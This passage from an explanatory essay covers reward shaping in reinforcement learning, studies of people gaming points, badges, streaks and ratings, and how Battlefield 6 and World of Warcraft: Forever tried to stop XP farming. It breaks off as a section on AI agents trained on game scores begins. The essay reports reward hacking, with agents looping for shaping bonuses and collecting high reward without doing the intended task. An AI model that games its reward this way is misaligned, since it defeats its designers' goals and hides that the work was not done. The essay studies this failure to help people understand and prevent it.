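*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when γ is below 1, single steps around a loop can still earn positive bonuses. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent stands still in a state with a potential of −100. Each step earns 0.99 × (−100) + 100, or 1 point. Discounted back to the start, an endless series of these points adds up to 100. An agent that walks to a goal with a potential of 0 also collects a discounted total of 100, so the bonuses give it no reason to stand still.

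### What the theorem guarantees

Ng and colleagues proved that adding a potential-based bonus doesn't change which policies are optimal. In Klassen's version of the proof, the bonus lowers the value of every action available in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the same. It also lowers the value of every policy in that state by Φ(s), so a policy that is nearly optimal with the bonus is nearly optimal without it.

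They also proved that if a designer knows nothing more about the task, a potential-based bonus is the only kind of added reward for moving between states that is sure to be safe. Any other kind changes the best policy in at least one task.

The theorem requires the task to be a Markov decision process, which means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. If γ is 1, Klassen also requires every policy to eventually reach a final state where no more reward is available and the potential is zero. For tasks that end, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) likewise requires a potential of zero in every final state. It also says that the guarantee still holds if the potential changes during training, so an AI model's estimates of progress can improve as the agent learns.

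Potential-based shaping stops the added bonuses from creating a new exploit, but it doesn't remove exploits already in the original reward. If players can collect the 6,000 XP for the rescue by slipping through a gap in the blacksmith's wall, they can still do so after the designers fix the goblins.

The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly an agent will learn. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a badly chosen potential can slow learning without limit by sending the agent to explore the wrong places. A perfect potential, however, would make learning easy. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains this by proving that, for several learning methods, the bonuses have the same effect as using the potentials as the agent's first guesses at how good each state is. The agent learns faster when those guesses are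 good because it has less to unlearn.

The rule about final states can mislead an agent early in training. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* studies agents that must reach a goal without stepping into lava. One of its potentials is zero at the goal and more negative farther away. Death also ends the task, so its potential must also be zero. An agent halfway to the goal therefore gets a bonus of 0.5 for stepping into the lava, but at most 0.12 for a step in the right direction. Over a whole attempt, the bonuses add up to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying is never the best policy unless it already was under the original reward. But an agent that has learned to look only a step or two ahead may still prefer to step into the lava.

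### Paying only the first time

A simpler remedy is to reward each achievement only once, as the rescue quest does. To do this, the system has to record what the player has done. Klassen describes a test by Ng and colleagues in which an agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to a goal. They included the number of flags collected so far in the state. Without that record, an agent on a particular square couldn't tell whether to head for the second flag or the third, and the designer couldn't give the two situations different potentials.

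A game company can simply store the record of what a player has collected or cleared on a server, but for a learning agent, that record multiplies the number of situations to learn about. Four flags collected in a fixed order need only five values, from zero to four, but ten camps that can be cleared in any order have 1,024 possible combinations. Hiding the record from the agent doesn't help, because the same kill would then earn 100 points one time and nothing the next, and the agent couldn't tell why.

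A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate, but it may still change which route an agent prefers, according to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines reward functions written by language models. If the game gave 1,000 XP for clearing the camp once, a five-minute detour to clear it would be worthwhile, because the quest gives only 750 XP in that time. But the player would lose only five minutes of the story rather than a whole evening.

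### When farming helps

In the examples so far, XP has worked only as a score. But in most games it also makes the character stronger, so some farming can help a player see the story sooner. Suppose the game has ten 40-minute quests, each with its own chapter of the story, and an hour at the original camp makes the character strong enough to finish each quest in 32 minutes. If we ignore the strength gained from the quests, the hour of farming saves 80 minutes later. The table compares three ways of spending 6 hours 20 minutes.

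| Way of playing | XP earned | Chapters finished |
|---|---|---|
| Quests only | 54,000 | 9 |
| One hour at the camp, then quests | 72,000 | 10 |
| Camp only | 76,000 | 0 |

Adding an hour of farming to a quests-only plan raises both XP and story progress, so it isn't a hack by Skalse and colleagues' definition. Staying at the camp for the rest of the session is a hack, because it raises XP by another 4,000 but loses all ten chapters. Farming stops being useful when another hour of it saves less than an hour of questing. If a second hour at the camp would shorten each quest by only one more minute, the player would spend 60 minutes to save ten.

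Unlike XP, the bicycle agent's reward for riding towards the goal didn't make the bicycle any faster or steadier, so another lap brought it no closer to arriving. XP is harder to fix because it is both a score and a source of strength. If the designers took back 1,000 XP each time the goblins returned, they would end the endless farming but also remove the strength that made the first hour worthwhile.

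## What do studies of people chasing points, badges and streaks show?

A designer can work out how many experience points a goblin camp gives, but not from that how many players will stay there or what they lose by staying. Researchers have measured similar choices in classrooms and on websites, where they can track people's behavior from day to day.

A score can change behaviour in three ways. Suppose a language app awards points for each finished lesson. One learner studies longer because of the points, as the designers intended. Another stops chatting with a Spanish neighbour, which earns no points, and spends the time on lessons. A third repeats the easiest lesson every night and learns nothing from it.

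### Pupils who game the tutor

Tutoring software sets problems, offers hints and lets a pupil move on once the answers are right. In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Baker, Corbett and colleagues studied pupils who get through the problems by exploiting the hints and feedback instead of thinking about the material. Some ask for help repeatedly until the software gives the answer. Others type 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until it accepts a number. The researchers called this "gaming the system".

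The study followed 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14, in five classes, through a two-lesson unit on scatterplots. The pupils took a test before and after using the software. During the lessons, observers watched one pupil at a time for 20 seconds, in a preset order, and noted whether the pupil was working, chatting, idle or gaming the software. They made 563 observations.

Pupils spent 3% of the time gaming, and the observers saw 24% of them do it at least once. Pupils who gamed more tended to do worse on the final test. The correlation was −0.38, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. Chatting about other things took up 11% of the time, but its correlation with the final score was −0.19, weak enough to be due to chance. After the researchers accounted for the first test and general school achievement, the correlation between gaming and the final score was still −0.34.

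| Pupils | Number | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed often | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never seen gaming, similar first score | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| Never seen gaming, all | 53 | 49% | 78% |

The eight heavy gamers started well behind most of the class, so the fairest comparison is with the 24 pupils who also knew little at first. Those pupils finished 24 points ahead of the heavy gamers. With only eight heavy gamers, a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in ten if gaming made no difference. The researchers also didn't decide who gamed, so whatever led a pupil to game may also have held back their learning.

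Boredom is an unlikely cause, because the heavy gamers spent about as much time on other distractions (15%) as pupils who never gamed (14%). Baker and colleagues offered two explanations. Gamers may care about finishing rather than learning, even when they are not gaming. Or they may game on the steps they find hardest, so that even a few minutes of it greatly harms their learning. The study couldn't distinguish between the two, and Baker later concluded that gaming has many causes. One is the software. When his group compared tutoring lessons on 79 features, a cluster of those features predicted a good deal of the difference in how much pupils gamed.

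Across several tutoring systems, 10% to 40% of students game the system at least some of the time, according to *Why Students Engage in "Gaming the System" Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* (Baker, Walonoski and colleagues, 2008). Gaming may be hard to study in a laboratory. One of Baker's colleagues wondered why anyone would study it, since the pupils she brought into her laboratory stopped when she told them to. But Baker observed that students in real classrooms typically started again as soon as the teacher walked away.

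### Votes for a badge

The tutoring study tested whether pupils had learned anything, but most research on points and badges has data only on the activity that the website counts. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, shows users' badges beside their names. Users also vote on questions and answers, which helps readers find the good ones. The Civic Duty badge requires 300 votes on questions or answers, and the Electorate badge requires 600 votes on questions. Electorate also has a condition on the mix of votes, but nearly everyone who reaches 600 question votes already meets it.

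In *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2013) analysed records from the site's start in July 2008 to the end of 2010. For each person who earned a badge, they counted days from the day it was awarded, leaving out people who weren't active for at least 60 days before and after. Voting rose substantially as people got closer to the badge, then fell almost immediately to near its usual level once they had earned it.

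People chasing the Civic Duty badge asked and answered about as many questions as before, so the extra votes came on top of their usual activity. Those chasing Electorate moved some of their effort to the kind of vote that counted, voting more on questions but less on answers in the days before they earned the badge.

Anderson and colleagues explain both effects with a model in which each person has a preferred mix of activities, p, and incurs a penalty for choosing a different mix, x. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences, ‖x − p‖², so it is small for small shifts and grows quickly for larger ones. For example, a user might prefer to spend 20% of actions on question votes, 30% on answer votes and 50% away from the site. Changing to 30%, 25% and 45% gives a penalty of 0.1² + 0.05² + 0.05², or 0.015. A shift twice as large, to 40%, 20% and 40%, gives a penalty of 0.06, four times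 as much. The model also assumes a fixed chance that a person leaves for good after each action. This makes a distant badge worth less, so people shift further from their preferred mix as the badge gets closer.

In one simulation of the model, a user who would have performed the rewarded action 5 times without a badge did the most extra work when the badge required 75. This gives sites that want more activity a reason to set targets far above what people would do on their own.

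Lining up records on the day of the badge can also make it look as if people chased the badge when they didn't. A voter might alternate between busy weeks, with 20 votes a day, and quiet weeks, with one vote a day, for reasons unrelated to badges. Twenty of every 21 votes fall in busy weeks, so the 300th vote probably does too. A chart of many such voters would show a peak around the day of the badge even if none of them knew the badge existed.

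*The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues, 2020) fitted a new model to data from thousands of Stack Overflow users and concluded that badges influence fewer people than earlier work had suggested, with most users indifferent to them. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2020) also found that the effect depends on the type of user, judged by how often and how intensely they contribute. Still, chance bursts of activity should produce a peak that looks much the same before and after day 0, whereas Anderson and colleagues saw voting drop as soon as people had the badge. It's also hard to see why a general burst of activity would reduce votes on answers. Most likely, a minority of users chase badges hard enough to move the average.

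The size of that minority is hard to establish because, as *Determining Impact of Social Media Badges* (2017) points out, researchers lack records of how the same people would have behaved without badges. Vote counts also don't measure how carefully people read. A user with 590 votes could earn the same badge by reading ten more questions closely before voting or by voting on ten without reading them.

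### When GitHub removed its streak counters

A change at GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, gave researchers a better comparison. Each profile used to have one counter for the programmer's current run of consecutive days with a contribution and another for their longest run. A contribution could be a saved change to the code, a proposed change or a reported problem. On 19 May 2016, GitHub removed both counters without warning.

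Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020), in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, treated this as a natural experiment, an outside event that changes people's circumstances much as an experimenter might. They reconstructed the streaks of 433,138 developers from more than 290 million contributions. The table's first two rows compare streaks begun in the first ten weeks of 2016 with those begun in the same weeks of 2017. The other two rows compare the year before the removal with the year after.

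| Measure | With counters | Without counters |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of streaks that passed 14 days | 26 days | 22 days |
| Share of those streaks that passed 100 days | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Days with just one contribution, in streaks of 60 days or more | 36% | 32% |
| Share of all contributions made at weekends | 21.88% | 21.79% |

Very long streaks changed most. The counters had encouraged some people to contribute every day for months, and fewer did so after the counters were removed. Other things could also have changed over the year, but streaks that began three weeks after the removal were already shorter on average than those that began three weeks before it.

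Days with a single contribution are this study's closest parallel to the language learner who repeats the easiest lesson. Before the counters were removed, these days became more common towards the end of long streaks, where they made up more than 40% of days. After the removal, the figure was about 36%. Moldon and colleagues think it unlikely that people who logged in just to keep a streak alive did useful work, but they didn't examine the code, and one careful correction can be worth more than a dozen hasty ones. Most single-contribution days probably had nothing to do with the counters, since they still made up 32% of the days in long streaks after the removal.

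Weekend work fell only very slightly for developers as a whole. Among those who reached a streak of at least 20 days, the weekend share fell from 24.3% to 24.0%. As a check, the researchers repeated their analysis with false removal dates. No earlier week in 2016 showed as large a drop as the real one, but some weeks in September and October did, so things other than the removal could also have caused a drop of that size.

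About 1,600 developers in the sample had joined challenges to write code for 100 days in a row. Many gave up their streaks within days of the public counter's removal. Others, motivated by the target, carried on to day 100, and a large number of them then stopped before day 105.

Developers also seem to have been keeping up with their friends' streaks. Before the removal, 38.6% of developers who had managed a streak of at least eight days had a mutual follower who had done the same. A year later the figure was 26.5%. The smaller number of streaks explains only part of that fall. When the researchers shuffled the streaks at random among developers, the figure fell less, from 17.9% to 14.0%.

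GitHub kept the coloured calendar that shows how active a person has been each day, so the study measures the effect of removing two counters rather than all scorekeeping. Introducing the counters might have had a larger or smaller effect than removing them. The researchers also excluded developers whose location they couldn't determine, because they needed time zones to work out when each day ended.

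### Chess players who stop at a peak

Unlike experience points, which usually only go up, a chess rating can fall, so a player who has just reached a high rating can protect it by not playing. Anderson and Green (2018), in *Personal bests as reference points*, looked for this behavior in 133 million games that 70,000 people played on the Free Internet Chess Server between 2000 and 2015. The site displayed each player's current and best ratings and announced a new best with a message and a sound.

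The researchers compared players whose latest win set a new personal best with players whose latest win left them slightly short of one. The chance of stopping for at least an hour rose by 4.5 percentage points, from about 22% to 26%, once a player passed the old best. Among people who normally played one game after another, it rose by 29% in relative terms. Players also stopped more often after passing a multiple of 100, which has no special meaning in chess.

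Anderson and Green attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Once a player sets a new best, the next defeat means falling below it. But the effect on the length of chess players' breaks was small. Among those who stopped, the median break was 752 minutes for players one point short of their best and 816 minutes for players one point past it, about an hour longer.

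Players also won about 1 percentage point more often than the trend predicted when a personal best was within reach. They may have concentrated harder, which is what a rating should encourage. But the researchers couldn't rule out that some used a computer's help or picked opponents whose ratings were too high, because this would look the same in the data as honest effort.

The rating formula makes it hard to gain points just by playing weaker opponents. Beating an equal opponent usually adds 8 points. Beating someone rated 200 points lower adds about 4, while losing to that person costs about 12, so a player has to win roughly 76% of such games to break even. In this data, players won 73%, so seeking out weaker opponents would, on average, have lowered a player's rating slightly.

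The averages may also hide large differences between people. *Personal bests and gender* (2024), which covers 22 million official games by more than 250,000 players, found that men and women differ greatly in how well they play around their personal bests and in whether they keep competing.

### Wanting the score itself

These records show what people did but not why. A programmer with a 200-day streak might be trying to impress an employer, build a habit or simply see the number rise. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen is concerned with the last motive. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple on holiday in Europe who turned down the opera because it wouldn't add enough steps to the count on their Fitbit bracelets. They also cancelled dinners with friends when they hadn't reached their daily goal. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

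In value capture, as he defines it, a person starts with values that are rich and subtle, or still taking shape. They then encounter an explicit and usually simplified version of those values in their surroundings, often from an institution, such as a score. They adopt that version unaltered, and it comes to dominate their decisions in that part of life.

Nguyen's main example is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine US News & World Report. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that applicants used to compare schools with different missions, which led many of them to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants seemed to assume they should attend the highest-ranked school that would admit them. Nguyen distinguishes these applicants from the schools' administrators, who chased the rankings because a drop meant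 fewer donations and students, and who could do so without changing what they cared about.

A player can farm experience points without value capture. Someone who spends an hour killing goblins to join friends in a harder dungeon still wants to play with friends. Value capture would mean turning down the friends because their dungeon gives less XP. Nguyen thinks clear goals are one of the pleasures of games, a temporary relief from the unclear values of ordinary life. The trouble starts when people want the same clarity in the rest of their lives and accept a simpler goal to get it.

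Surveys may not detect the change. In what Nguyen calls application capture, an academic still sincerely says that the point of research is truth and understanding, but judges each new article by its citation count. Something similar happened to Nguyen himself, according to *The Score*, a 99% Invisible episode about his 2026 book of the same name. He absorbed his profession's ranking of journals from the way colleagues talked, grew bored with what he was writing and nearly left philosophy.

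Nguyen objects to value capture even when the score is accurate. A Fitbit could count every step correctly and still give its owner the wrong goal. He argues that people live better when they adjust their values in response to experience. As a beginner at rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He was much happier when he started looking for elegant climbs and trying to move gracefully. Individuals can't adjust an institution's score in this way, because it has to mean the same thing for everyone.

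Nguyen treats value capture as well documented, but the evidence is weaker on motives than on behaviour. An applicant who follows law-school rankings may be making a sensible career decision, because employers also care about them, and Nguyen accepts that this is true of some applicants. Espeland and Sauder relied partly on what applicants wrote in online discussions, where it's difficult to tell whether someone wants the rank itself or the job it could help them get.

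### Scores that help people do what they value

*The Value of Value Capture*, a reply to Nguyen, defends using game-like scores in everyday life for modest goals, such as getting fitter or sharing housework more fairly. Suppose a couple agree on points for each chore, and after a month one of them has earned 80% of the total. Although the points don't measure everything that keeps a home running, they reveal an imbalance that both partners may want to correct.

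Nguyen accepts much of this. People buy Fitbits, or learn languages with the app Duolingo, because they expect points and levels to motivate them to do what they already want to do. A score that helps someone overcome weakness of will may even give them more control over their life. He also excludes from value capture anyone who uses a score as a tool and keeps checking it against the original purpose, such as a Fitbit user who asks after a few months whether all those steps have made any difference and is willing to drop the target if they haven't.

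So the disagreement is largely about how often people keep up that checking. Nguyen says he has heard many people describe how they started wearing a Fitbit to be healthier or happier, then realised years later that they had forgotten that goal. Those are anecdotes, and people who walk more and feel better have less reason to tell him. Even a person who now cares only about steps may be healthier than before, at least until they walk on an injured knee to meet their target.

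The makers of a language app could test this more directly than the studies of Stack Overflow, GitHub and chess did. None of those studies randomly assigned people to see a score or not, and none had a separate measure of what the score was for. The makers could hide points and streaks from a random half of their new learners, and after six months ask all of them to hold a conversation with a native speaker. If the learners who saw the points and streaks had finished more lessons but spoke no better, the extra lessons would have taught them little. The makers could then hide the streaks from everyone and see who kept studying.

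## What happens when designers try to stop farming?

Game companies can change a rule overnight and see within days how players respond. Battlefield 6 in October 2025 and World of Warcraft: Forever in November 2026 both changed their XP rules several times within weeks of release. Some changes stopped only part of the farming, and others took XP from players who weren't farming.

### Battlefield 6 and the bot servers

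Battlefield 6 is a military shooting game that Electronic Arts released on 10 October 2025. Players earn XP to rise in rank and unlock weapons and attachments by completing challenges, such as making a set number of kills with a particular tool. The game also includes Portal, which lets players make custom versions of the game by moving buildings, rewriting the rules and filling a server with bots (computer-controlled soldiers).

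The designers expected people to build farms with these tools. In *How Battlefield 6's Portal lets you build your own war* (Yang, 2025), senior game designer Olivier Thivierge said the team feared that low-effort XP farms would crowd out inventive creations. But the team also knew that players care about XP and wanted them to earn it wherever they played, so it planned two kinds of server. Verified servers, which stay close to the normal game, would give normal XP. Custom servers would give about as much on average, but only for time played, "so that there is no risk for exploits". Time seemed a reasonable measure for a mode such as Top of the World, in which teams race up a mountain and kills matter less than climbing.

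Farms still appeared on launch day. According to PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6 officially nerfs XP farming servers into the ground*, they took up so much server space that for days nobody else could host a match. Players could unlock the last sniper rifle by lying prone on one of these servers and shooting bots in the head. The plan to reward only time can't have applied everywhere, because players on custom servers earned XP from their match scores until the studio stopped it.

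Battlefield Studios, the developer, found in its data that many servers existed mainly to earn XP, inflate statistics and collect awards by defeating bots. In a statement quoted by Henderson, in *Battlefield Studios Announce Battlefield 6 Portal ‘XP Farms’ Will Soon be Patched*, the studio said it understood the appeal of faster progress and of testing equipment without pressure. But it objected that Portal kept running out of capacity, so people who wanted to play with others struggled to create or find a match. The farms harmed other players by using servers they wanted, whereas a Civilization player who chops down forests all evening spoils only their own game.

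About a week after launch, the studio sped up progress in the ordinary game. Around the same time, it began cutting rewards on custom servers. Windows Central's *RIP BF6 Portal* found that many of these servers now gave only a bonus for completing the match, and no longer gave XP for winning, scoring or earning awards. Kills there also no longer counted towards daily missions or challenges.

Reports differ on which servers lost progression. Windows Central reported that servers with no farming features seemed to be losing it too. PC Gamer's writer looked at servers in western North America and found that most still gave full XP, including the writer's own, which was mostly bots. A few farms advertising "GUNLESS BOTS, EASY XP" were also unaffected. PC Gamer concluded that staff seemed to be flagging servers by hand. Both reports could be accurate if the change was arriving gradually, as Windows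 Central thought, but both describe a studio that couldn't cleanly separate farms from other servers.

The studio then capped XP on bot servers, and later introduced a simpler rule. A verified server would give full XP only if its host switched off Bot Backfill, the setting that fills empty places with bots. Custom servers would still give less. The new rule doesn't require anyone to judge what a server is for, but servers whose hosts want bots only until enough people join also lose full XP.

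Many players thought the studio was treating a symptom, saying they farmed because ordinary progress was too slow and the challenges were too hard. One challenge, which required 30 kills with an adrenaline syringe, made Windows Central's writer never want to use the gadget again. The studio accepted part of this criticism. GamesRadar+'s *Battlefield 6 devs are waging war on XP farms* reported that, alongside the later restrictions, the studio acknowledged that some players considered farms necessary because of difficult or faulty challenges, and said it was working on those challenges.

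Slow progress probably made the farms more popular, but it can't explain all of them, since the first ones opened before most players had spent a full day in the game. Some players may have remembered Battlefield 2042, which introduced Portal. Farms had filled that game too, and the studio had responded by cutting XP. The studio later reworked the game's challenges, but Windows Central thought Portal never recovered. The studio also had a commercial reason not to make ordinary progress too fast. As PC Gamer pointed out, Battlefield 6 sells tokens that double a player's XP, and few people would buy them if XP were plentiful.

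One popular reply to the studio suggested letting custom servers give weapon XP and progress on assignments, but no XP towards the player's overall rank. A parent with little time could then unlock equipment without appearing to be a veteran. This would separate XP's use as a source of strength from its use as a score. It would protect the meaning of rank, but people would still have a reason to fill servers with bots.

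### World of Warcraft: Forever

Blizzard released World of Warcraft: Forever, a reworked version of its original online role-playing game, on 4 November 2026. Its dungeons are built for small parties, and each party enters its own copy. After a party kills the monsters, it can leave and reset the dungeon to bring them back, so players can farm the same dungeon for XP whenever they like.

During the beta, a public test before release, Blizzard cut the XP for killing monsters in dungeons and moved most of a dungeon's value into quests, which a character can complete only once. According to GameTechReport's *WoW: Forever Hotfixes* (2026), the aim was to stop repeated runs of one dungeon from being the fastest way to reach level 60, the highest level.

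Players objected, and Blizzard adjusted the numbers several times. On 1 October it halved the extra XP that dungeon quests gave over ordinary quests, citing feedback on levelling speed. A week later it raised the XP for dungeon kills by about 20%. A developer known as Aggrend wrote that the fastest dungeon levelling should be "very close, if not equal" to the fastest questing.

On 8 November, four days after release, Blizzard raised XP for dungeon kills by another 50%. In a forum post quoted by Output Lag, Blizzard said it did this so that "it feels better to go back in for more runs". If Blizzard applied the increase to the value then in use, a kill gave about 1.8 times as much XP as at the start of October (1.2 × 1.5). Blizzard kept its earlier reduction in dungeon quest bonuses.

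Opinions were split on whether this was enough. Players estimated that kills now gave 36% to 45% as much XP as in the original game, but Blizzard hadn't published a baseline. One player with a level 32 character earned about 3.5 bars of XP (sections of the on-screen progress display) in just under an hour in Razorfen Kraul. Another reported a bar every five minutes in Wailing Caverns, or 12 an hour. Razorfen Kraul is meant for levels 25 to 30, so the first player had outgrown it, and the two runs are weak evidence of the general rate. PC Gamer's Harvey Randall, who had played for about 150 hours, thought dungeons were mostly fine and suggested another 10% as a compromise.

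Blizzard's designers wanted players to run a dungeon more than once, but didn't want dungeon grinding to be the best way to level. Aiming for equal speeds left little room for error, because everyone levelling for speed would choose dungeons if they were even slightly faster. Faster dungeons would also make boosting more rewarding, and Blizzard introduced a stricter rule against boosting five days after the increase.

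### An anti-boosting rule that lasted a day

Blizzard had already told beta players that nobody in a party would get XP for a kill if one member's level was "vastly higher" than the monster's. Its notes for 13 November replaced this with a much lower limit, so that a dungeon kill would give no XP to anyone if the monster was "trivial" to any party member. A trivial monster, which the game marks in grey, is so far below a character's level that killing it gives that character no XP.

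The notes included no reason for the rule, but it made the classic boost worthless. It also penalized friends who had levelled at different speeds. "A level 19 shouldn't torpedo a level 13," one player wrote, in a forum thread that passed 300 replies. The rule caused another problem in the largest dungeons, which contain monsters of widely different levels. A character at the right level for the end of Blackrock Depths might find the first monsters trivial, and then the whole party got nothing for killing them.

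The next day Blizzard said the rule had "missed the mark" for some dungeons and narrowed it. A party now gets no XP for a kill only if its highest-level member is more than 12 levels above the monster. If that member is level 45, level 33 monsters still give XP, but level 32 monsters give none to anyone in the party, even a level 30 member who would find them hard to kill. A level 19 player now blocks XP only from monsters at level 6 or below, so the friends who complained could play together again.

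Early replies on the forum were mostly grateful, and one player said they would rather see a company go too far and then step back than make changes that had no effect. Parties already inside a dungeon had to reset it before the new limit applied.

The narrower rule still stops a level 60 character from boosting beginners through the Deadmines, because no monster below level 48 gives XP to a party with a level 60 member. But a level 30 character can take beginners through a dungeon of level 18 monsters without triggering the rule, so boosters can continue with weaker characters, although their runs will be slower.

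Blizzard also made it harder to repeat dungeons quickly. On 13 November it made ordinary monsters in one dungeon, The Drowned City, stay dead for two hours instead of one. A week later it cut the number of times players could reset and enter each dungeon from ten an hour to five, according to Connolly's *All Class and Dungeon Changes in November 20 Hotfix* (2026). A party reaches the new limit only if its runs average less than 12 minutes. The limit wouldn't affect a party like the one in Razorfen Kraul, whose run took nearly an hour, but it would affect a strong character taking beginners through quickly. The 3 December changes, which Connolly also published, did not alter the dungeon XP rules.

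### Saving quests for level 60

Blizzard removed another old trick before release. Level 60 is the maximum, so characters who reach it have no use for XP. The original game converted the XP from any quest handed in at level 60 into gold, which gave players a reason to keep questing. But players approaching level 60 began stockpiling completed quests so they could hand them in at 60 for the extra gold. GameTechReport says Forever dropped the conversion to end this.

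The first players reached level 60 on 6 November and discovered that their quests no longer gave the extra gold. One of them, the streamer JokerD, said a developer had told him the change was intentional, according to Output Lag. But it reduced players' income to an unintended extent. Only about a quarter of quests in the original game gave gold directly, so the conversion had been an important source of income. Removing it affected everyone near the top level, including players who had never saved up a quest.

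On 10 November, Blizzard added gold to most quests of level 48 and above instead of bringing the conversion back. The amount stays the same when a character reaches level 60, so a player who waits until then to hand in a quest gets no extra gold and loses the XP. The change restored some of the lost income.

### Comparing the repairs

Both companies could choose from several kinds of repair. In the table, a respawn is a monster's return after it dies, and curation means staff decide which activities deserve full rewards. Players have already found some of the exploits in the last column, and the others are what one would expect from the rules.

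| Repair | What it blocks | Whom it wrongly hits | What it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Staying at one source for hours | People repeating a fight to practise or to help a friend | Rotating between several sources |
| Caps | Farming without limit | People who play rarely but for a long time | Farming up to the cap on several characters |
| Level-difference rules | Boosting by a much stronger player | Friends at different levels | Using a helper just inside the limit |
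| Slower respawns | Camping beside one source | People who need that monster for a quest | Moving to the next-best farm |
| One-time rewards | Repeating the same task | People who enjoy replaying it | Saving the reward until it is worth more |
| Pay by time | Farming kills or points | People who achieve a lot in a short session | Leaving the game running |
| Curation | Farms that staff can recognise | Makers of unusual but honest modes | Disguising a farm |

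Diminishing returns make each repetition worth less than the one before. The invented goblin camp gives 1,000 XP for five minutes of fighting, while a quest gives 750 XP for the same time. If each clearing of the camp gives 80% as much XP as the previous one, the first three give 1,000, 800 and 640 XP, so a player who wants XP will clear the camp twice and then switch to the quest. Even a player who never left would earn no more than 5,000 XP in total, because 1,000 / (1 − 0.8) = 5,000.

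But four such camps close together would undo much of this. Clearing each one twice would give 7,200 XP in 40 minutes, more than the 6,000 XP for the quest. To prevent this, the designers would have to count all goblin camps together, which would also reduce the XP of an ordinary traveller who fights a few goblins at each camp along the road.

A cap is easier to explain, but it doesn't change the reward until the player reaches it. Blizzard's limit on resets applies to each dungeon separately, so a fast group can alternate between two dungeons and still make ten runs an hour. A daily cap on XP would prevent this, but it would be hard on someone who can play only on Saturdays, and other players might treat it as a daily quota.

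Level-difference rules can reduce XP gradually or cut it off completely. Blizzard's older limits on boosting reduced XP, and boosters made up for it by going faster. Speed can't make up for getting no XP, which is a good reason to use a cutoff. The disadvantage is that under the 12-level rule, a party can go from full XP to none because one member gained a level on the way in.

Slowing respawns to stop farming also affects players who kill the same monster for other reasons. Blizzard doubled the wait in The Drowned City, but in the same notes it shortened the wait for Techbot, a monster that players need for a quest in Gnomeregan. Designers can set each wait separately like this, but a longer wait helps only where it inconveniences few other players. Destiny's players moved on when Bungie slowed the respawns in the cave they were farming.

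The surest way to stop repetition is to give each reward only once, as dungeon quests in Forever do. But players who have finished the quests then have little reason to return, which is partly why Blizzard had to raise the XP for kills. A reward that players can collect only once may also be worth more at some times than at others, as the stockpiling of quests in the original game showed.

Designers who award XP for time don't have to decide which kills deserve it. But Thivierge was wrong to think this carried no risk of exploits, as the idling programs in Team Fortress 2 had already shown. On a Battlefield server that rewarded only time, players would have no reason to shoot bots or even touch the controls. If designers check for activity, as Valve did, players can try to fake it. Time also has little to do with skill, so a rank earned this way would mostly reflect how long someone had been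 connected.

Curation is the only repair in the table that can take a server's purpose into account. Staff can see that a room of unarmed bots is a farm and that a server for practising with jets is not, even if both produce many easy kills. The Battlefield farms were also easy to find at first because hosts advertised them with phrases like "EASY XP" in the server name. A host who removed the phrase would be harder to catch. Staff also have more work as the number of servers grows, and if they mistake an honest server for a farm, its players may leave because they no longer earn XP.

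### Removing the reason to exploit

Designers can sometimes remove the reason for gaming a system, so they don't have to catch players or restrict what they do. In Civilization 3, surplus research was lost when a technology was finished, so players constantly adjusted their taxes to avoid the waste. Civilization 4 ended this by carrying the surplus over to the next technology. An empire that makes 21 units of research a turn can then finish twenty 100-unit technologies in 96 turns instead of 100, without touching its taxes. The change also helped players who had never bothered with the adjustments.

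Blizzard's fix to quest gold works similarly, since players of both games no longer gain by managing the timing. Such fixes can still create new loopholes. For example, if a city built walls at double speed, a player might order walls and carry the doubled surplus production into something more useful. The designers would have to remove the wall bonus from any surplus.

Civilization 3's attempt to stop reloading was less successful. Computers calculate seemingly random numbers from a starting number, called the seed. The game stored the seed in each saved file, so a replayed battle always ended the same way. Johnson wrote in Game Developer that reloading after every bad result could make the game very slow, and that his team hadn't expected players to complain when reloading no longer changed the result. Players could also still cheat, because someone whose attack had failed could reload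 and choose not to attack.

The team made the saved seed an option that was on by default and that players could switch off when they started a game. Johnson concluded that a designer "can't go wrong" by giving players control over their own experience. One reader objected that options require people to make decisions they may not understand. Johnson agreed, and said this was why the team had put the option on an advanced settings screen.

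Another reader described reloading in Dark Sun: Shattered Lands, a role-playing game in which some characters gain a random 1 to 10 points of health at each new level. A low result is a lasting handicap, so players reload until they get a better one. A third reader replied that saving the seed would treat only the symptom, and that designers should remove results that players find unacceptable. If the character always gained 6 points, players would have no reason to reload. Battlefield players made much the same argument when they asked the studio to fix the challenges before acting against the farms.

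An option like Civilization's would be harder to offer in Battlefield 6. A Civilization player who reloads battles alone against the computer doesn't affect anyone else, but a Battlefield player who chose to farm would still take up a server and could use the weapons unlocked there against people who had earned theirs in the ordinary game.

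## What happens when an AI agent is trained on a game's own points?

Game companies design their points for human players, but researchers have often trained AI agents on them. Using a game's score saves researchers from writing a reward function and gives the agent feedback every few seconds instead of once at the end of a long game. Dharna and colleagues collected several cases in which agents earned high rewards without playing as the researchers intended. The game cases date from 2016 to 2023, and the later retelling doesn't always match the original papers.

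### A boat that circled for targets

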